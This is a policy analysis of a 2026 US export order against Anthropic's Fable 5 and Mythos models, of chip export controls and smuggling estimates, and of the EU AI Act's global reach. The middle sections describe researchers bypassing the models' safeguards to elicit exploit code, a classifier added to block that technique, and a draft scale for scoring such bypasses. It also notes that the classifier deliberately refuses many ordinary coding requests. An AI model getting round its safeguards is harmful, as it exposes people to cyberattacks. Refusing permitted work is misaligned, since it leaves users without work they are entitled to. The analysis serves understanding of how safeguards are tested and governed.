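Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

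Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second is a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item.

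Lawyers doubted that using a model through a network counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS's old advisory opinions, which put cloud access outside its rules, were still on its website. The user of a hosted model also never receives the weights or the source code. The department's position was even weaker for foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS has said that merely potential access is not a release.

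The department might reply that a customer can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to object code, which BIS excludes from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with a model one.

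Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority more plausible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, because the export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models, not a particular kind of answer. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that the safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

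The letter was also far broader than the military intelligence rule it relied on, which concerns named countries. The letter applied equally to a hospital in Seoul and a Russian spy agency. Anthropic already barred users in China and Russia. A broad ban could still make sense if the department feared that spies would use accounts in friendly countries, but Lutnick did not give that reason.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process it must complete under the Export Control Reform Act before identifying an emerging technology. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the technical evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in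 July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

No court has decided who is right. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The department could therefore use the same legal theory again, and a developer would have to comply before suing. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

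### Two accounts of the danger

Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as much as to its model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials described the controls as a last resort. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

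Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also said the government had explicitly approved the release. Another source close to Anthropic said only that the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, which does not necessarily mean it approved.

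Anthropic argued that the researchers had obtained nothing special from Fable 5. They had got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names as having been tested on the exploit code could also write it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

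Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders broadly agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SecurityWeek, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Kimi K2.7's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, so a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed an American model for the tasks in Amazon's report.

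The government's best reply is that the report mattered even though the first result was harmless, because someone who can get past the safeguards might also reach more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and almost all human experts. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

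That reply depends on whether the researchers' method could reach the more dangerous abilities. Fox Business reports that the method unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic says it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. The government has not published a technical assessment that would settle the disagreement. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's reported view.

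The difference between the models was also one of degree. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) cites a British government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's earlier model, succeeded more often. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy himself had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

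### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each exchange with the model and blocks those that look dangerous. The company sorts requests related to hacking into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as making ransomware
- high-risk uses that defenders also need, such as writing code to exploit a flaw
- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
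- harmless uses, such as fixing bugs

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups and allow the last. They also deliberately block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A wider margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through but causes more refusals of ordinary work. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, and says the Amazon researchers got only into this margin and did not reach the abilities it protects.

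The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure does not cover techniques that nobody has found yet, and Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

In exchange, Fable 5 refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. The change may therefore have done little to stop attackers from finding those vulnerabilities, but it made Fable 5 less useful to defenders.

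Fable 5 returned worldwide with the new classifier. A programmer in Nairobi repairing a bank's payment system now gets whatever extra protection the classifier provides, and more mistaken refusals, because of talks between an American company and the American government. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But Anthropic's account of the June review names only the US government and partners such as Amazon, not Kenya or any other excluded state.

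According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. He said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

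In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated US agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for this work, and to tell the agencies quickly about significant safeguard failures. The EU receives some comparable information because Anthropic signed its code of practice. Because Malaysia receives no comparable information, American officials may learn of a serious weakness in a model used there well before Malaysia's government does.

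### A scale for severity

In June, there was no agreed way to rate how serious the researchers' finding was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
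| Breadth | For how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0, "informational", to 4, "critical". Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

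Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards then and made it find the flaw, the gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore measures how much danger one model adds to what is already available. As rival models improve, the same failure scores lower, even though the total danger may be growing.

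By Anthropic's account, the June finding added little or no capability, so it would probably rank at or near the bottom of the scale, even though it took two models offline. An official who believed it unlocked Mythos's full abilities would score it much higher. The scale could not have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether the method let an attacker do anything that other tools could not.

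The scale is an early draft with no legal force, and Anthropic has invited comments from governments, researchers and civil society. A Malaysian agency could respond, but the companies would decide what to do with its comments. If the US government used the scale to decide when to act against a model, the scale could affect access in countries that never approved it.

### Reach and speed without a published standard

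Less than five hours after a letter reached Anthropic, the order had cut off a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Chip controls and the AI Act don't work this way, because a chip keeps running after its supplier loses a licence, and the European Commission can remove a model only from the EU market. The US government could act so quickly because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could not have recalled the copies.

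Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, American customers lost access along with everyone else, which also gave Americans a reason to oppose the order. A company that verified nationality could have cut off only foreigners, and that ban might have lasted longer because it would have affected fewer American voters and businesses.

The order's effect on risk is much less clear than its effect on access. For almost three weeks, people in Kenya could not use Fable 5 and were safe from anyone who might have misused it. But they and criminals could still use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and defenders lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. The order lowered the risk only to the extent that Fable 5, with its safeguards partly bypassed, was more dangerous than the models that remained available.

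The government has not published a standard that explains its decision. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had judged all models by the same test and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. In July, Kessler told the House committee only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Anthropic had warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow gap in its safeguards, nearly all new releases would stop. Releases continued, so the government evidently wasn't applying that standard to everyone.

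Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the testing process in President Trump's executive order. His remark supports critics who call that process licensing in all but name. But developers still do not know how safe a model has to be to avoid losing foreign customers.

### Safety or politics

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court when the order arrived. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, saying it showed the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

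Some of the evidence supports a safety motive. The warning came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, the White House consulted the NSA before acting, and Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. While the order was in force, the government also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms than with Anthropic, to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

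But the government sent OpenAI a request before release, whereas it sent Anthropic an order with penalties after release. That difference could reflect hostility towards Anthropic, or just the fact that OpenAI agreed and, by the government's account, Anthropic had refused. Officials could also have been sincerely worried and quicker to act because they distrusted the company. Telling these motives apart would require seeing how the administration responds when a developer it likes refuses to withdraw an equally capable model with a similar flaw.

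## Measurements of how far US chip controls reach

US control over chips depends on where they end up, who can rent them and how good the alternatives are, because a supplier cannot switch off a chip as it can a hosted model.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records are a good guide to where they go. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines customs records with estimates of Chinese production. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent or so to all other countries.

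The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18 percent of AI chips by number, so the average chip there has little more than half the world average computing power.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. The unit is better for comparing training than running finished models. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese buyers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models.

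Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share by location and Microsoft's by ownership. Both sets of figures probably understate China's computing power. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership data, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's earlier counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little information is public.

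Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), studied the cloud, where most countries would have to rent computing power. They examined nine large providers with about 70 percent of the world market. Of the providers' 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these were in only 33 countries, and that only 24 countries had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

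This census counted similar numbers of AI regions in the United States (26), China (22) and the EU (27). Because it counts every region equally, whatever its size, it shows where customers can rent AI chips but is a poor measure of how many they can rent. It also leaves out smaller local providers.

Hawkins and colleagues examine how much AI computing power is on each country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. Most of the chips were Nvidia's, including those in European-owned data centres, so a country can have plenty of computing power on its territory, in data centres owned by its companies, and still need American permission to expand.

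### Why a local data centre can answer to foreign law

Under international law, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. Malaysia therefore has jurisdiction over an American company's data centre in Johor because it is in Malaysia, and the United States has jurisdiction because the operator is American. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The American chips in the Johor data centre are also subject to US re-export rules, regardless of who operates it.

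In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used public information to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value, though Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources.

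The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value. If they had left those projects out, the American share would have been 75 percent (48 ÷ 64). Their data collection ended in 2024, before many of the largest AI projects began.

These figures measure how many data centres the US government could try to regulate through their operators, not whether it would succeed, because Malaysia might order the operator to do the opposite. Stanford HAI, a research institute, found a similar problem with the "sovereign" services that Microsoft, Google and other American companies sell to foreign governments. These services can give a country more control over its data and its use of a model, but the country's dependence on foreign suppliers often changes form rather than ending.

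### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. For comparison, ChinaTalk puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at about 460,000.

Epoch based this estimate on indictments and news investigations that describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 200,000 chips in the known cases did reach China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch considered rates across that range plausible and used a median of 25 percent.

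Epoch checked the result against the black market inside China, where reporters had found dozens of sellers. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate from this method was 700,000 H100-equivalents over two years, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases, and Epoch combined the two estimates.

Two cases, Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90 percent of the documented total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them to China, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers arrived there. If courts rejected the larger claims, the estimate would have to fall.

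Other researchers have produced similar numbers. CNAS estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the analyst started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

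The next table compares Epoch's range with China's other computing power (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents) and the world total (about 22 million). Both figures follow from percentages Epoch gives.

| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of China's total | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Share of the world total | 1% | 3% | 7% |

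Smuggling may therefore have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power without bringing China close to the United States. Epoch AI had also concluded that China would remain well behind, because Chinese companies would need millions more chips to catch up with the large American cloud companies. Far fewer chips are enough to train a dangerous model. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimated 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers.

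Trade statistics also suggest that large numbers of chips are reaching China despite the controls. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Mismatches in trade data are common, partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of AI servers.

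Nanos and colleagues also say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, so if the figure refers to whole data centres, it would be enough to power about 1.1 million H100s. That total is within Epoch's range, though it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

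Some of the evidence comes from counting chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Indonesian officials later raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks with no chips. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether chips that Megaspeed brought into the country have left.

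Missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's are. The whole $7.5 billion can't simply be added to the estimates of smuggling, because it is unclear how much of it is for chips that physically entered China and how much is for chips located abroad that Chinese firms used, which was generally legal at the time.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group analysis, cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, and had delayed the listing for months. If those reports are right, some of the chip leakage came from weak enforcement, and better enforcement could reduce it without any new rule.

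### Chips rented abroad

Epoch's smuggling figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and there is no good public estimate of how many they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates how many they could have rented. It estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available on the commercial market. The rest were sold to China, went to companies that do not rent out chips, or were reserved for American frontier developers.

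If Chinese companies rented 7 percent of that, they would have had about as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, by Epoch's median estimate. The true share could be much lower or higher. A rented chip can train a model as well as a chip in Beijing can, so Chinese developers may have considerably more computing power than one would estimate from customs data.

BIS's November 2026 rule now requires licences for much of this business, and suppliers and banks reacted before BIS had decided many applications. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers may therefore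 have to wait for its chips.

### Chinese chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, which are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is the best single indicator of the Chinese industry's progress, though other Chinese companies also make chips.

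The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which stores data beside the processor and delivers it quickly. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, Epoch expects its output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment also prevent Chinese factories from making processors as dense as those made in Taiwan. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

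SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and colleagues publish, made an older forecast that was more optimistic about China. It calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Epoch's forecast is lower because it counts finished AI chips, which also need enough memory. If Chinese memory production grows faster than Epoch expects, the number of finished chips will be closer to the older forecast.

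Even a small share of the world's chips can support a large training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A 90-day run at 40 percent of the chips' top speed would perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. The same run at 10 percent of top speed, which allows for Huawei's weaker software, would still perform about six times as many operations as the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

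It is less clear how well Chinese chips work for training. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, for Huawei's chips. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported the chips were used for some training, but Huawei did not say at which stage. Fine-tuning a finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips would be a much smaller achievement than training it on them from the start.

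For now, Malaysia cannot easily replace American chips with Chinese ones. Huawei does not make enough chips to meet China's own demand, and its chips are slower than American ones. Because the best alternative is worse, the United States can still set demanding conditions for a country that wants to train large models.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Epoch calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That lag is much shorter than one would expect from the difference in computing power. The American share of computing power is roughly seven times the Chinese share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, China would need about 25 months to increase its computing power sevenfold.

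Several factors probably explain the difference. Researchers publish many of their methods. Chinese developers can copy some abilities from American models through distillation, and they also use smuggled and rented chips. American companies need much of their computing power to serve customers. Halving China's chip supply would therefore probably delay its best models by less than nine months.

An average lag is a poor measure of any particular danger. The best recent evidence on hacking comes from GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Epoch tested it on the "patch gap", the period between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. During that period, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who have not updated yet.

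GLM 5.3 built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Epoch ran the tests offline and could not get the same result with Chrome.

Bogaart and colleagues reported the test seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. GLM 5.3's task was easier than finding an unreported flaw, so it may not have caught up with Mythos. But anyone can download GLM 5.3, so a Firefox user in Nairobi faces this risk whatever conditions the United States attaches to Nvidia's chips.

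Export controls can delay the release of an open-weight model by making its training slower or more expensive. Once the developer publishes the weights, exporters' conditions don't govern how people use them. An attacker still needs some chips, but $1,000 of computing power is far too little for any licensing system to detect.

### Does delay help?

Defenders of chip controls argue that a delay gives everyone time to prepare. If browser makers use seven months to get fixes to users faster, an open model like GLM 5.3 will do less damage when it arrives, including in Kenya. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the damage. Project Glasswing is evidence that companies do use such time, since its members repaired software before similar hacking tools became widely available, but Epoch's success against Firefox shows that their repairs were incomplete.

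Anthropic and others make a related argument about AI systems that help build their successors. According to Rhodium Group, they believe American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. The argument is stronger if being ahead actually makes American developers more cautious, but the chip rules don't require them to use their lead that way.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other critics argue that strict controls push China to build its own industry, and that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips is better. Nvidia would profit from selling to those companies, but some independent evidence supports part of the argument. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes how Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train them. Huawei's chip output has nearly doubled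 in a year.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, argues that selling American chips would barely slow Huawei, because a lack of chipmaking equipment limits its production and Beijing can guarantee it customers by restricting imports. China did restrict imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025, which supports this argument. Beijing evidently wanted a domestic chip industry even when American chips were available, although earlier American bans may have helped persuade it.

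Legal sales could also add substantially to China's computing power. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million H200-class chips, which is more computing power than Huawei will produce all year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

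Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under a looser and a stricter policy. The looser policy lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. The stricter one stops H200 sales and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
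|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

The American advantage is larger under strict controls in both columns. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, the right comparison is between slow growth under the looser policy and fast growth under the stricter one, and the American advantage is fivefold in both cases. The critics' case therefore depends on showing that controls greatly speed up Chinese production. Huawei's shortage of memory and equipment is evidence against that until about 2028, when Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease.

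An excluded state benefits from a large American advantage only if that advantage delays dangerous models or makes them safer. If the controls delay a Chinese developer's release of a model like GLM 5.3 by a few months, Kenya has that much longer to update its software. But Kenya has no say in how long the delay lasts, and the same controls may make its own companies wait longer for chips.

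## Studies of whether EU rules change AI worldwide

Researchers cannot easily observe whether an EU law led a developer to make its model safer outside the EU, whereas they can count chips at a border. Most studies therefore look at what companies write about the EU AI Act, or at when they release their models in Europe.

Four studies from 2026 investigate whether EU rules change AI worldwide, each using different evidence. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) examines what large companies disclose about their use of AI. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searches the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for references to the EU AI Act. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, compares release dates across markets. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive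 versions of developers' safety frameworks.

| Study | Sample | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors | 2025 | About 7 percent cite the AI Act as a framework they follow |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 4.2 million repository descriptions, 1 million discussions and 73 million change records | 2016 to September 2026 | About 1,500 mention the Act |
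| GovAI | 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | June 2018 to May 2026 | 11 percent came late to the EU or never arrived |
| Zhu | 710 commitments in 12 framework revisions by seven developers | 2023 to 2026 | 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them |

### Companies that cite the AI Act

In July 2026, Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reported that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data were based outside the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, adds that more of them came from the United States than from any other country.

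Only 13 percent of the companies in the sample named any formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53 percent cited the AI Act, or about 205 companies and 7 percent of the sample. The 47 percent of these based outside the EU are about 96 companies, which is 3 percent of the sample because most companies named no framework.

Companies in the EU also cite the Act much more often. The sample includes 676 companies from European countries other than Britain, though a few are presumably from non-members such as Switzerland. At least 16 percent of the EU companies must therefore cite the Act, compared with at most about 4 percent of the others.

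A foreign headquarters does not exempt a company that sells AI in Europe from the Act, although Euronews wrote that the companies outside the EU had no legal obligation to follow it. An American bank with German customers may cite the Act because it has to comply. Its compliance would count as a Brussels effect in Bradford's main sense only if the bank also used the same safeguards for its customers in Kenya.

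Citing a law is weaker evidence of the law's influence than changing a product. A sentence in an annual report takes little effort to write, and a company may include it to reassure investors. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 44 percent of companies had published an AI strategy, but only 12 percent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Fewer than 3 percent reported keeping a formal register of their AI models, without which it is hard to check that every model meets a rule.

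Some companies may have better practices than they disclose. The researchers used a language model to read public documents and told it to record only explicit evidence. Staff checked at least 10 percent of the sample and companies could correct their own entries, but a company that had changed its products without writing about it would still count as having done nothing. However, the sample favoured large companies, which disclose more, so the 7 percent figure is probably too high for companies in general.

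The best evidence in this dataset that the AI Act influences companies is how often they cite it compared with other frameworks. Among companies that named any framework, 53 percent cited the AI Act, 12 percent the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and 10 percent international ISO/IEC standards. Companies evidently give more attention to a law with large fines than to voluntary guidance, even if that attention does not always change their products.

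On Hugging Face, only about one record in 50,000 mentions the Act. Many repositories hold small experiments that the Act barely affects, so the wording of the mentions is more informative than their number. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that developers mostly claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone, such as the user, and seldom explained how they complied. Some wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose.

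The researchers had to read every match themselves because more than half were irrelevant. About 1,400 of the irrelevant matches came from the letters "AIA", which also stand for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. The researchers searched only for explicit mentions, so they would have missed a developer who retrained a model to satisfy the Act without saying so. Their data also end a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

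### Late releases in Europe

A company that launches a model in the United States but holds it back in Europe is treating the two markets separately, which is evidence against a single global version, at least while the delay lasts. Fortune (2025) gives the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025.

GovAI found that 11 percent of releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent in Britain. The dataset contains 68 such cases and apparently counts the two markets separately. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause of 56. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

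Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Britain has broadly the same data protection law as the EU but fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the data end before the Commission could impose fines. The study is good evidence that companies divided their markets in response to privacy law, but it is too early to show how they will respond once the AI Act is enforceable.

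The causes are also uncertain because companies do not always explain a delay, and a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame regulation. Meta accounts for an unusually large share of the cases. About 26 percent of its releases were late or missing in the EU, so the average for all four developers does not represent the other three well.

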